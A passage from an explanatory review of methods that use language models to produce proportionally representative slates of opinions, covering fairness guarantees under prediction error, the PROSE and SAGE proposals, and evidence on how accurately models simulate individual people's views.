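3. Chatbots should put privacy and data security first.
4. Chatbots should avoid giving false or misleading information.
5. Chatbots should emphasise privacy and collect data only with consent.

A fresh sample of 100 people rated how well each statement captured their full opinion. Fish and colleagues then matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. Seventy-five people said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly", 18 said "mostly", six said "somewhat" and one said "not at all". Nobody rated another statement on the slate higher than their assigned one.

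Four of the five statements concern privacy or user control, but this is roughly proportional, since 72 of the original participants had raised one or both themes without prompting. The seven less satisfied people had varied complaints. At least three of them thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the privacy risks. The slate doesn't include this view, but three people is far below the quota of 20.

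The ratings show that people liked the statements, but are weaker evidence for the method. Few people would reject a rule against misleading information, and the pilot had no rival slate for comparison. A later version of the paper replaced the pilot with a trial on abortion, which divides people much more sharply. In that trial, 84 of 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. The figure was 78 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing everyone's answers, so most of the success did not depend on the selection method.

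Fish and colleagues also looked for BJR violations in the abortion trial by treating each slate's statements as possible objections to the other slate. The largest group with a complaint against the researchers' slate had five people, and the largest against the single-prompt slate had nine, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. This is encouraging, but the check covers only a few of the statements that people might prefer.

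### A guarantee that allows for errors

The original proof says nothing about a model that makes mistakes. Boehmer and colleagues extend it by giving each kind of error a parameter:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β | A predicted rating can be wrong by up to β points in either direction. |
| γ | A generated statement has at least a share γ of the supporters that the best statement would have. |
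| δ | Those supporters may rate it up to δ points lower. |
| μ | The model finds good statements only up to a share μ of the permitted length. |

The parameter μ is included because GPT-4o often wrote less than the word limit allowed. Perfect queries have β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1.

Their method also requires more supporters for longer statements. If the slate may have *B* words, a statement of *c* words needs *cn*/*B* supporters, rounded up. The method starts at the highest rating and looks for a statement that enough people rate that highly. When it finds one, it adds the statement to the slate and removes the required number of its supporters from consideration. When it finds none, it lowers the required rating and tries again.

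The resulting slate satisfies (*b*, *d*)-cBJR, a version of BJR with costs and two allowances for error. Here *d* is a multiplier on group size, not the VC dimension. A group *S* has a valid complaint about a missing statement α of length *c*(α) only if, for some rating θ,

- |*S*| ≥ *d* · ⌈*c*(α) · *n*/*B*⌉,
- every member rates α at θ or higher, and
- every member rates their assigned statement below θ − *b*.

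Boehmer and colleagues prove that their method rules out such complaints for

*b* = 2β + δ and *d* = 1/(γμ).

Errors about ratings raise how dissatisfied people must be before they can complain, and errors in finding supporters or using the word limit raise the number who must complain together. The prediction error counts twice because the method can underrate a good statement by β and overrate the statement it assigns by β.

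Suppose there are 100 participants, a limit of 100 words and ratings from 1 to 6. If the queries are exact, 20 people can claim a 20-word statement. If instead β = 1, δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9, then *b* = 3 and *d* = 1/0.72 ≈ 1.39, so the group needs 28 people. If all 28 would rate the missing statement 6, the guarantee ensures only that at least one of them has a statement they rate 3 or higher. If they would all rate it 4, the guarantee ensures only a rating of at least 1, which every statement already gets.

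In the running example, B has 22 members and would lose its protection, which requires γμ to be at least 20/22, or about 0.91. Modest errors can therefore remove a small group's only claim, while A's 60 members would still be enough to claim two statements.

### What no method can avoid

Better algorithms could improve this guarantee only slightly. If predictions can be wrong by one point, a statement that someone rates 3 and another that they rate 1 can both get a predicted rating of 2, and no method that relies on those predictions can tell the two apart. Boehmer and colleagues extend this idea to prove that no method can guarantee a rating allowance smaller than 2β + δ, so the allowance in their result is the smallest possible.

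For group size, they prove that no method can guarantee a factor *d* as low as

(1/μ) · |*W*| / (γ|*W*| + 1),

where |*W*| is the number of statements on the slate. With the values above and five statements, this is about 1.11, compared with the 1.39 that their method achieves. The gap shrinks as slates get longer. With 20 statements, the lower bound is about 1.31.

These results all describe the worst case. To see what usually happens, Boehmer and colleagues simulated 60 participants with opinions on five issues. With exact queries, their method never violated the exact standard. With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, the most thorough version violated it in 45 of 100 cases, although participants' average satisfaction fell only from 4.49 to 4.26. Small errors may therefore do little harm on average but still leave some group with a valid complaint.

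### Applying the theorem to measured errors

The theorem needs a bound that holds for every participant and every statement, but researchers usually report averages. In the abortion trial, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. That average does not give a value for β, because some errors must have been larger.

In the earlier chatbot data, ratings ran from 0 to 4. About 1% of the statements that participants rated 0 had a predicted rating between 3 and 3.5, so β was at least 3. The allowance 2β is then at least 6, which exceeds the whole scale, so every slate passes and the guarantee is trivially true for that model.

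Fish and colleagues have a partial answer, because their method needs only the order of the ratings to be right. If a model rated everything one point too low, the slate would not change. When two real ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the correct order 86.7% of the time, and 83.3% of the time when both concerned the same statement. The model could not have reached the second figure just by recognising popular statements. But it got about one in six of those same-statement comparisons wrong, and there is no theorem for turning that error rate into a guarantee about the slate.

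The other three parameters are even harder to measure. To know γ, for example, researchers would have to know the best statement anyone could have written. Fish and colleagues instead compared GPT-4o's statements with participants' own. They took random groups of four people and scored each statement by how satisfied the least satisfied member would be with it. A generated statement beat all four members' own statements 61% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. However, the discriminative query estimated the members' satisfaction, so this test could miss any error that the two queries share.

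### PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version called PROSE, which needs only some text from each person and a word limit. They tested it with GPT-4o on four datasets. Three each contained online drug reviews by 80 people and had a limit of 160 words. Two of these were about a birth control pill. In one, all ratings were equally common, and the other had only very low, middling and very high ratings. The third was about a weight-loss drug. The fourth dataset contained comments by 41 people in a Polis consultation on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and had a limit of 164 words.

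They compared PROSE with four alternatives:

- a version with five places and no limit on the length of each statement;
- a clustering program that gave each cluster its share of the words;
- a single prompt that contained everyone's text;
- a single prompt that contained only the topic.

Each cell in the table gives the average rating of people's assigned statements, on a scale from 1 to 6, followed by the percentage of tested objections that violated BJR with costs.

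| Method | Birth control, equal ratings | Birth control, selected ratings | Weight loss | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Five places | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
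| Prompt with topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had the best scores on every dataset, and 14 of the 16 differences in average rating were statistically significant. The other two were on the weight-loss reviews, where even the prompt that contained no reviews scored nearly as well. A rating of 3 means that a statement captures a majority of the details in a person's text, with some omissions or contradictions, and a 4 means that it captures about two thirds. PROSE's scores are respectable for slates with only two to four words per person.

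GPT-4o predicted all of these ratings, and no reviewer or resident gave any of them. The prompt was different from the one inside PROSE and more expensive. To check the predictions, Boehmer and colleagues took 51 Bowling Green participants and picked five comments that each had voted for and five that each had voted against. For 84% of these people, the average predicted rating was higher for the comments they had supported. This is better than the 50% expected by chance, but the model still failed for eight of the 51 people, even with ratings averaged over five comments.

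The tested objections were also narrow, since all of them were statements that PROSE had generated. A slate can score well without being pleasant to read. Of the 14 statements in the first birth control slate, many repeat that the side effects outweigh the benefits, and one is just the word "Disappointing." Each slate took 31 to 65 minutes to produce, which is acceptable for a consultation but far too slow for a chatbot.

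GPT-4o is now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of either study with a 2026 model. Current models may well predict ratings more accurately, and Fish and colleagues point out that their theorems will still hold as models improve. Recent theoretical work has moved to related problems. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) look for one statement instead of a slate. They use the proportional veto core, which lets each group block a share of the possible statements that matches its size. Their algorithm finds a statement in this core from samples of people and statements, and they prove that no algorithm can do so with fewer queries.

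### Whose agreement models predict badly

An average error can hide a large error for a small group. In the running example, B has 22 members, two more than the quota. If the model fails to predict that three of them agree with a B-statement, B appears to have 19 supporters and may lose its only place. At the same error rate, the model would miss about eight of A's 60 supporters, leaving A with enough for two places. The same error rate can therefore affect groups differently, and the available evidence suggests that error rates also differ between groups.

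*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) tested how well language models predict politicians' votes. All the models were most accurate for centre-left and progressive groups and least accurate for groups at both ends of the political spectrum. The Llama and Qwen versions tested are now dated, but this pattern of errors would do the most damage to a slate, because the groups with the least predictable votes are often small.

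Models also exaggerate how far people's identities determine their opinions. In the US General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but they appeared to explain 60 to 69% in the models that *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for a model. A model with this fault would tend to overlook a conservative who opposes conscription or a liberal who supports it. It could also miss agreement across political lines, such as the shared support for insurance in the Taiwanese consultation on Uber.

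Other research finds that simulated people differ too little from one another, a problem called flattening. The two findings are compatible if models exaggerate differences between groups and understate differences within them. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that a model simulating individuals strongly favoured the most probable answer, often with little or no variation. If 80% of a demographic group supports a policy, such a model may predict that every member does, so the ballots would omit the views of the other 20%. Asking the model for the group's distribution of answers generally worked better. This helps estimate percentages, but BJR needs to know which people agree with which statements.

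Fish and colleagues' query has two advantages over these simulations. It uses each participant's own words and ratings instead of a demographic description, and it averages over the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely answer. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews studies in which records of individual respondents made simulations more faithful, which supports the first choice. But predicting agreement with new statements is still difficult. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a model that Kim and Lee trained on the General Social Survey. It predicted people's missing answers well but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey, and a newly written statement is more like those questions.

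Models can also underrepresent minority views when they write the text. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, then measured how well model-written summaries of 1,000 opinions represented them. Every model tested represented people who answered yes less well than the other participants. One proposed reason is that uncommon opinions are easy to overlook among so many. Some participants may have misjudged how common their views were, but the result fits the other evidence.

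A developer who claims a proportional guarantee should therefore report prediction errors separately for each group, especially for groups near the quota, and not just an average across everyone. None of this proves that the slates in the two studies were unfair to minorities, because those slates came from a different kind of prediction. But both teams acknowledge that they have not resolved the risk of bias against certain viewpoints.

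### Checking the slate with real votes

Real votes can reveal these errors before anyone relies on a slate. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a procedure they call "trust, but verify". After the model produces a slate, participants vote on its statements and on statements written by other participants. The organisers adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements reveals a BJR violation. If one does, they can run the process again or choose a slate that satisfies BJR for the statements with real votes. However badly the model performs, the result is no less fair than an ordinary election among those statements.

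Organisers can also avoid generated statements. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) applies BJR to opinions that participants wrote, using a rule called DiverseBJR that also favours variety. This removes the errors of the generative query, but the selection cannot include a compromise that no participant proposed.

*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) offers a further check for people whom a finished text has neglected. It uses payments much like those that certify core stability, and calculates how much money each participant would need for the supporters of each selected item to cover its cost. People with unusually low budgets are probably underrepresented. In a test on a summary of an online consultation, the low budgets pointed to statements in the comments that favoured improving traffic flow but were barely reflected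 in the summary.

All of these checks take time and require available voters. An assistant that consults simulated people while it answers, as Kraiczy and colleagues propose, has neither the time nor the voters, so how well its slate represents people depends on how accurately it predicts their agreement.

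## Consulting simulated people while answering

*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* proposes simulation-augmented generation (SAGE). The assistant asks simulated members of a reference population for their judgements in their own words, combines the replies into one answer, and shows the user whom it consulted and how representative the answer is. The paper argues that the usual approaches to alignment are poorly suited to questions of value because these questions have no ground truth, whereas an assistant that mirrors society leaves the judgement to the user.

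SAGE replaces a question whose answer nobody can prove, such as whether conscription is right, with a factual one, such as what Canadians think about it. An assistant can still report those opinions incorrectly, so the argument for SAGE works only if the simulations are accurate, the assistant selects fairly among them, and the final text reflects their responses.

### Choosing whom to ask

Kraiczy and colleagues study how to select the simulated people an assistant consults. A population may have millions of members, of whom a developer simulates *n*, perhaps 1,000. For each prompt, the assistant asks only *k* of them, perhaps ten. Generative social choice is too slow to run for each prompt, so the candidates are the replies that the *n* simulations would give.

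Let *r*ᵢ(*p*, *o*) be the reward of response *o* to prompt *p* for participant *i*, a number that measures how much they value it. A slate satisfies reward PJR+ if, for every ℓ from 1 to *k*, every response *c* missing from the slate, and every group *S* of at least ℓ·*n*/*k* participants, at least ℓ responses *o* on the slate satisfy

max *r*ᵢ(*p*, *o*) ≥ min *r*ᵢ(*p*, *c*),

where both the maximum and the minimum run over the members of *S*. The right side is the reward of *c* for the group member who likes it least. Suppose there are 100 participants and five places, and 40 participants all value a missing response at 0.8 or more. The slate must then contain at least two responses that someone among the 40 values at 0.8 or more. As with PJR, one satisfied member per response is enough, so the other 38 or 39 may get much less.

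An assistant rarely knows these rewards, so the method also has a geometric form. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, which gives its position in a space. Kraiczy and colleagues use a model trained to place two responses close together if people who hold one tend to agree with the other. Let *v*ᵢ be participant *i*'s position and Δ the distance between two positions. The condition, now called mPJR+ (the *m* stands for metric), requires at least ℓ responses *x* on the slate to satisfy

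min Δ(*v*ᵢ, *x*) ≤ max Δ(*v*ᵢ, *c*),

again over the members of *S*. If every position has length 1 and a reward is the inner product of two positions, then *r* = 1 − Δ²/2. A higher reward then always means a shorter distance, and the two conditions are equivalent.

### The algorithm on six points

To find such a slate, Kraiczy and colleagues use a version of the spatial expanding approvals rule. Every participant starts with one unit of money, and each response costs *n*/*k*. Circles grow around all the responses at the same speed. Once the participants inside a circle together have *n*/*k* left, they pay for its response, which joins the slate.

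Their six-point example shows how this differs from k-means, a standard clustering method. Participants 1 to 4 hold the same view, at (0, 0). Participant 5 is at (1, 0) and participant 6 at (0, 1). With three places, each response costs 2. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. At radius 0, the four people at (0, 0) have 4 units. Response 1 joins the slate, and participants 1 and 2 pay for it.
2. Participants 3 and 4 still have 2 units, so response 2 joins, also at radius 0.
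3. Only participants 5 and 6 have money left. A circle around response 3, at (0, 0), reaches both of them at radius 1. A circle around either one's own response reaches the other only at √2, or about 1.41. Response 3 therefore takes the last place.

K-means places *k* centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Here it can put one centre on each occupied position, which makes the sum zero, and it selects responses 1, 5 and 6. This slate fails mPJR+ because the four people at (0, 0) fill two quotas and agree exactly, so they are owed two responses at distance 0 but get only one.

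The result looks less favourable to the algorithm from a reader's point of view. Its slate contains the same opinion three times and omits the other two, while the k-means slate includes all three. K-means fails only because it doesn't repeat a view. Repetition is a reasonable way to show that a view is common, but someone who wants to know the arguments learns nothing from the second copy. In the pension-fund case, all four responses the algorithm picked begin with nearly the same sentence.

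Forcing the clusters to have equal sizes doesn't help k-means satisfy mPJR+. In another example from the paper, three of nine people are at the centre of a triangle and two are at each corner, again with three places. Balanced k-means groups one person from the centre with each pair and picks a response from each corner. The three people at the centre are enough to fill a quota, but no chosen response is at distance 0 from them. On the same nine points, the expanding approvals rule gives all three places to the central view, which a third of the people hold. The three people at the centre are enough to select the first response, but the two people at a corner are too few to select one on their own. As the circles around the responses grow, those around the two remaining central responses reach enough of the other six people first.

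The mPJR+ condition itself does not require such uniform slates. One response from the centre and one from each of two corners would satisfy it, as would responses 1, 2 and 5 in the six-point example. Designers who want variety could therefore look for the most varied slate that satisfies mPJR+.

The guarantee follows from the payments. Suppose everyone in a group of at least ℓ quotas would approve a missing response once its circle reached a certain radius. By then the group must have less than one quota's worth of money left, or it would have bought that response, so it has spent more than ℓ − 1 quotas' worth. Each response on the slate costs exactly one quota's worth, so the group must have helped pay for at least ℓ of them, each at that radius or a smaller one.

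Kraiczy and colleagues also made the rule faster. For *n* simulations and *k* places, an earlier implementation took time proportional to *k*²*n*⁴, while theirs takes time proportional to *n*² log *n*. With 1,000 simulations and ten places, this reduces the number of steps from about 100 trillion to about ten million, ignoring constants.

### How many people to simulate

A slate that is fair to 1,000 simulated people may be unfair to the population they came from. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a random sample is enough for an approximate guarantee if its size is

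*n* = ln(2*kN*/δ) / (2ε²), rounded up.

Here *N* is the size of the population and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. A group must make up at least ℓ/*k* + ε of the population to claim ℓ places, where ε is the extra share required beyond ℓ/*k*.

For eight billion people, ten places, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the formula gives 15,997 simulations. The paper gives roughly 9,000, but that is the result for ε = 0.04. Even the larger figure is small relative to the population. Eight million people would need about 12,200 simulations, so a population a thousand times larger needs fewer than 4,000 more.

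The formula gives much weaker guarantees for small pools. With 1,000 simulated people drawn from the United States population of about 340 million, ε is about 0.11. A group would then need 21% of the population to be sure of one place in ten, about twice the 10% that exact proportionality would require. With 310 simulated people, it would need 30%. These are worst-case bounds, and most samples will represent smaller groups better than they imply. But a developer who wants to guarantee representation to any group making up a tenth of the population needs far more than 1,000 simulated people.

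The theorem also loosens how closely the slate must match a group. On the unit sphere, the angle between two positions measures disagreement. If every member of a group is within an angle β of some missing response, the theorem guarantees only that enough responses on the slate are within 4β. For β = 20°, the missing response would give each member a reward of at least 0.94, but the guaranteed reward is only 0.17. When β is 45° or more, the theorem guarantees nothing. It also assumes that each sampled person's response perfectly expresses their view.

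A second version of the result replaces 4β with a factor of three in distance. The number of simulations it needs grows with the number of dimensions in the embedding, not with the size of the population. Embeddings commonly have hundreds of dimensions, so this version is unlikely to save simulations in practice.

### Choosing before asking

If the assistant knows where each participant stands on a prompt, it can run the algorithm on those positions and ask only the simulations of the *k* people selected. This saves the time and computing power needed to ask all *n* simulations and discard most of the replies. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that this gives the same slate as asking everyone first, provided each simulation returns a response its human counterpart would value most.

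Real simulations are imperfect, and the assistant must usually predict positions as well. Three angles describe the resulting guarantee:

- β is the largest angle between any member of the group and the missing response they would prefer. It measures how closely the group agrees and is not an error.
- α is the largest angle between any person's real view and what their simulation says.
- η is the largest error in predicting the position of a simulation's reply before the simulation has given it.

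Each row of the table gives the angle within which the slate must have enough responses and an example with β = 20°, α = 15° and η = 5°.

| What the assistant uses | Guaranteed angle | Illustration | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's real positions and perfect simulations | β | 20° | 0.94 |
| People's real positions and imperfect simulations | α + β + the smaller of α and β | 50° | 0.64 |
| Replies from all *n* simulations | β + 2α | 50° | 0.64 |
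| Predicted positions, then *k* replies | β + 2α + 4η | 70° | 0.34 |

The last row describes the method that Kraiczy and colleagues propose using in practice. Its proof goes from real views to predicted positions and back. Each direction includes the simulation error once and the prediction error twice, because the predicted positions of both the person and the response may be wrong.

Larger errors soon make the guarantee useless. With α = 25° and η = 10°, the angle is 110°, which corresponds to a negative reward, so a response that the group dislikes could satisfy the guarantee. Both errors are maxima over everyone in the pool, so a single badly simulated person can raise α for the whole population, even if the slate would be nearly the same without them.

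A developer can measure η by running every simulation offline and comparing the replies with the predictions. To measure α, the developer needs to know what the real people think about the same prompt, which is the information that simulation is supposed to replace.

### What the experiments measured

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on political opinions and on personal advice. The political data came from a Remesh session in which 310 people, chosen to match the US population, discussed the 2024 campus protests. That session had only four questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,000 more on related topics, such as police tactics and military aid. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, simulated each participant using their demographic profile, written answers and votes on other people's statements.

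The advice data covered 992 posts and 4,567 users from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. HumanLM, a model trained on this kind of data, simulated each user from a summary of their Reddit history.

For both datasets, the researchers trained a cheap model to predict where each simulation's reply would land. They then compared four ways of choosing *k* people, for every *k* from 3 to 10:

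- the expanding approvals rule on the actual replies of all the simulations;
- the same rule on the predicted positions;
- k-means on the predicted positions;
- random selection.

The researchers measured the share of test prompts on which the slate satisfied mPJR+. Running the rule on all the actual replies always satisfies this condition, so it scored 100%. Among the three methods that use only *k* simulations, the expanding approvals rule scored highest on both datasets at every slate length. For the Reddit data, the researchers checked the slates on a subsample of 300 users, because checking time doubles with each extra place on the slate.

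One of the Remesh questions was whether students should be allowed to set up protest camps on university property. With four places, the rule picked two opponents, one supporter and one person who called the issue a grey area. K-means picked four opponents and failed the test. A random selection of three opponents and one supporter passed.

All three methods did worse as *k* grew. Kraiczy and colleagues suggest that the smaller groups that can claim places on longer slates are more sensitive to prediction errors. With 310 people, a group needs 104 members to claim one of three places but only 31 to claim one of ten. A slate also fails the measure if even one group has a valid complaint, and more groups can complain when the quota is smaller, so the decline may exaggerate how much worse the longer slates are.

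A more serious limitation is that the experiments treat the simulations' replies as people's real views. In the notation above, they set α to zero and test only the effect of η. Even the summaries of the Remesh participants that the predictor used came from their simulations' earlier replies. The scores therefore measure how faithfully a slate represents the simulated pool, which can differ greatly from the people it is based on.

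In the Reddit data, when a real user had judged that the person asking was in the wrong, HumanLM reversed the verdict 87% of the time. Suppose 20 in every 100 users would give that critical verdict, and a slate has ten places, so every ten users can claim one. The 20 critics could claim two places. If the simulations reversed 87% of their verdicts and made no errors in the other direction, fewer than three critics would remain in the pool, too few to claim a place, and a slate with no critics could score perfectly.

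### How accurate simulated people are

The most encouraging evidence comes from simulations built on detailed information about each person. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* describes simulations of more than 1,000 people based on two-hour interviews. The simulations matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would get 68% right.

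Such figures can look good even when a model predicts individuals poorly. *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) cites a project whose simulations answered 72% of new questions correctly, or 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. It also cites a later assessment of 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies, where the correlation between simulated and human responses averaged only about 0.2. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can often be right by guessing the common answer. Such guesses do little to identify who disagrees, which a proportional slate depends on.

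Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, tested the kind of geometry that the selection algorithm uses. They compared choices between pairs of policy proposals made by 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil with the choices made by simulations of the same people. In Chile, the simulations matched the choices of their human counterparts 51 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a smaller set of choices, a simple model that predicted the generally more popular proposal was right 68% of the time, compared with 53 to 61% for the simulations.

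The simulated people were also far too similar to one another. In the main comparisons, the variance of their positions was 0.4 to 10.5% of the human variance. Even at 10.5%, the standard deviation of the simulated positions was only about a third of the human one.

Shrinkage alone would not change whom the algorithm selects, because if every distance halved, the growing circles would reach the same people in the same order. But the arrangement of opinions also changed. In Chile, the distances between policy proposals in the simulated space correlated at most 0.14 with those in the human space. Shrinkage still makes prediction errors larger relative to real differences of opinion, and the selected simulations may give almost identical replies even when the people they represent disagree.

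Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model behind the Remesh simulations, and a Qwen model of similar size. Both models answered 42 European Social Survey questions as respondents from 30 countries, with each respondent described by up to 20 background details. Their predictions of individual answers were close to worthless in every condition. Adding the country's name to a basic profile raised the typical correlation with real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but further details did not consistently help. Averaging neighbouring countries' survey results gave a more accurate estimate of the level of opinion than any version of the models. Kraiczy and colleagues gave the same Llama model people's own words and votes, which probably helps, but they did not check the simulated replies to the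 new questions against the participants' real opinions.

Newer models have some of the same faults. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, which comes from a company that works on synthetic research. When researchers rephrased a question, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models always gave the same answer. On an 11-point scale about immigration, people used every position, but the OpenAI model used only 6 to 10. A slate built from those replies could not represent anyone at the lower end.

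Some models simulate a person more accurately when given more information about them. Adding the person's earlier survey answers and a structured summary of their self-description to a demographic profile reduced average error on a 0-to-1 scale by 0.04 to 0.05 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by about 0.03 for Claude Opus 5. Mistral's error appeared to rise slightly, though missing answers make that result uncertain. Developers therefore need to test each combination of model and profile.

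Predictions about groups are more accurate than predictions about individuals. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave models the real national result for a survey question and asked how particular groups differed from it. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction of the difference right about 79 to 83% of the time, and Imam's own model, which his company sells as part of a simulation platform, got it right 84% of the time. An assistant could use such predictions to report how opinion varies with age or region, but they do not identify which members of a group disagree with the rest, and they require an existing national poll on that question.

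Opinions on much-polled topics are easier to simulate, even without the real result. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report simulations that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published the work with Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in human respondents. The result is still a problem for SAGE, because simulation would be most useful on questions nobody has polled.

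Pew Research Center concludes from existing studies, including its own experiments, that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. Each of these faults could remove a minority from the pool before selection begins. No selection rule can correct this, because every rule takes the simulated opinions as given.

For now, the evidence supports using simulations to suggest points a user might want to consider, but not telling the user that ten simulated people proportionally represent a country. A developer who wants to make that claim could ask a sample of the real participants to rate their simulations' replies to new questions. Those ratings would provide the estimate of α that the theorems require.

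### From the slate to the prose

Kraiczy and colleagues warn against using their selection method without accurate simulations, confidence estimates and a suitable interface. Even if the selected replies accurately represented the public, a model would still have to turn them into an answer, and the paper's theorems don't restrict how it orders, shortens, merges or comments on them.

Removing repetition can undo proportionality, even though it is usually good editing, because the algorithm represents a large group by selecting several similar replies. Suppose the slate in the running example has one B-statement, one C-statement and three A-statements that say almost the same thing. A summary without repetition would give each group one sentence. The 60 members of A would then get the same space as the 18 members of C, which is the false balance that proportional slates are meant to prevent.

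If the assistant reports numbers, it should give each view's share of the whole pool and warn that the people are simulated. The slate it consults is not a random sample, so the slate's proportions are poor estimates of public opinion. In the six-point example, an assistant could truthfully write that all three people it consulted agreed, although a third of the pool held other views. The assistant has already predicted a position for every member of the pool, but it would still need a way to turn those positions into distinct views.

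The order of the replies may also matter. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia reversed the order in which their simulations saw two proposals, between 12% and 31% of the choices changed. A model that writes a summary could similarly favour whichever replies come first in its prompt. Developers could test for this by shuffling the replies, generating several answers, and checking whether each view keeps the same prominence.

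The fairness conditions could also apply to the finished text. The word-count version of balanced justified representation (BJR) already treats space in the text as the resource to be shared. An auditor could match each sentence to the views it expresses, count the words, and look for a group large enough to claim more space than its view received. This would detect a group whose view the summary had shortened or dropped. It would miss differences in tone, such as introducing one view with "experts worry" and another with "some people feel". To detect those, developers would need to show the answer to people who hold each view and ask whether it represents them fairly.

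## Whether simpler selection methods already represent people

Designers need formal fairness conditions only if ordinary selection methods break them. Three studies tested this on real opinions: comments from Polis and Reddit, comments from Remesh, and questions the public proposed for expert panels. In each study, at least one common method served a large group badly. Where researchers measured the downside of preventing this, it was small.

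### Picking the comments with the most approvals

Halpern and colleagues compared the simplest method, picking the comments with the most approvals, with methods based on Proportional Approval Voting (PAV). They used 13 Polis consultations with 87 to 1,000 voters and 31 to 1,719 comments, and chose slates of five, seven and ten comments from each, for a total of 39 problems. They used a statistical model to fill in the missing votes so they could simulate each method.

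Checking extended justified representation (EJR) directly would have taken too long, so they used a quicker and stricter test. For each comment *c* missing from the slate, they calculated how much adding it would raise the average PAV score per participant:

Δ(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σ 1/(|*A*ᵢ ∩ *W*| + 1), summed over the supporters of *c*.

If Δ(*c*) is below 1/*k* for every missing comment, the slate satisfies EJR. A slate that fails this test can still satisfy EJR, so failure indicates only a possible violation.

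Selecting the most-approved comments failed the test in 38% of cases, even though this method used everyone's votes. In one Reddit dataset, which combined voters from a general politics forum and a conservative one, ten comments were to be selected from 2,135 for 608 voters. When the ten most-approved comments were selected, about 60% of voters approved at least seven of them, but about 25% approved one at most. A PAV-based method using the same votes reduced that 25% to less than 10%.

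Real platforms have only a few votes from each person, and approval totals alone may not reveal that a group has distinct views. Suppose organisers must choose two of three comments. Half the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve 2 and 3. Every comment has 50% approval, but a fair slate must include comment 1. If nobody votes on more than one of the three, the organisers can't tell the comments apart, and a random pair leaves out comment 1 a third of the time.

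For some slate lengths, if a method decides in advance which comments to show people, the number of voters it needs grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. Doubling the comments would then multiply the voters needed by about 2,000. Halpern and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive method that shows new participants the current slate and promising alternatives, and swaps comments as votes come in.

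The adaptive method's guarantee still requires an impractical number of voters in the worst case. For five places, 100 comments, 20 votes per person and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 2.2 billion, or about 6.5 million if the slate has to protect only groups twice the usual size. With real opinions, however, an improved version that collected 20 votes from each of at most 1,000 people passed the test in 83% of cases. This was better than the result of choosing the most-approved comments using all the votes, although the improved version used only a fraction of them.

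### What justified representation costs

Many platforms rank comments by engagement or civility without considering representation. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such rankings satisfy justified representation (JR) and how much they lose when JR is required. The study used ten questions about protests from two Remesh sessions, with 105 to 310 participants per question. It selected eight comments for each question, so the quota was an eighth of the participants.

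They ranked the comments in three ways:

- Engagement counts how many people approve a comment.
- Diverse approval takes the lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants.
- The civility-type ranking uses Google's Perspective API, which scores a comment's text for seven qualities, including respect, reasoning and compassion.

The price of JR is the best possible score divided by the score of the slate that satisfies JR, so a price of 1.05 means a loss of about 5%.

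| Ranking | Questions on which it satisfied JR | People who approved nothing on the slate | The same, with JR imposed | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Civility-type classifier | 10 of 10 | 5% | 2% | 1.12 |

The paper's text gives the classifier's price as 1.18, but its figures for the ten questions average 1.12.

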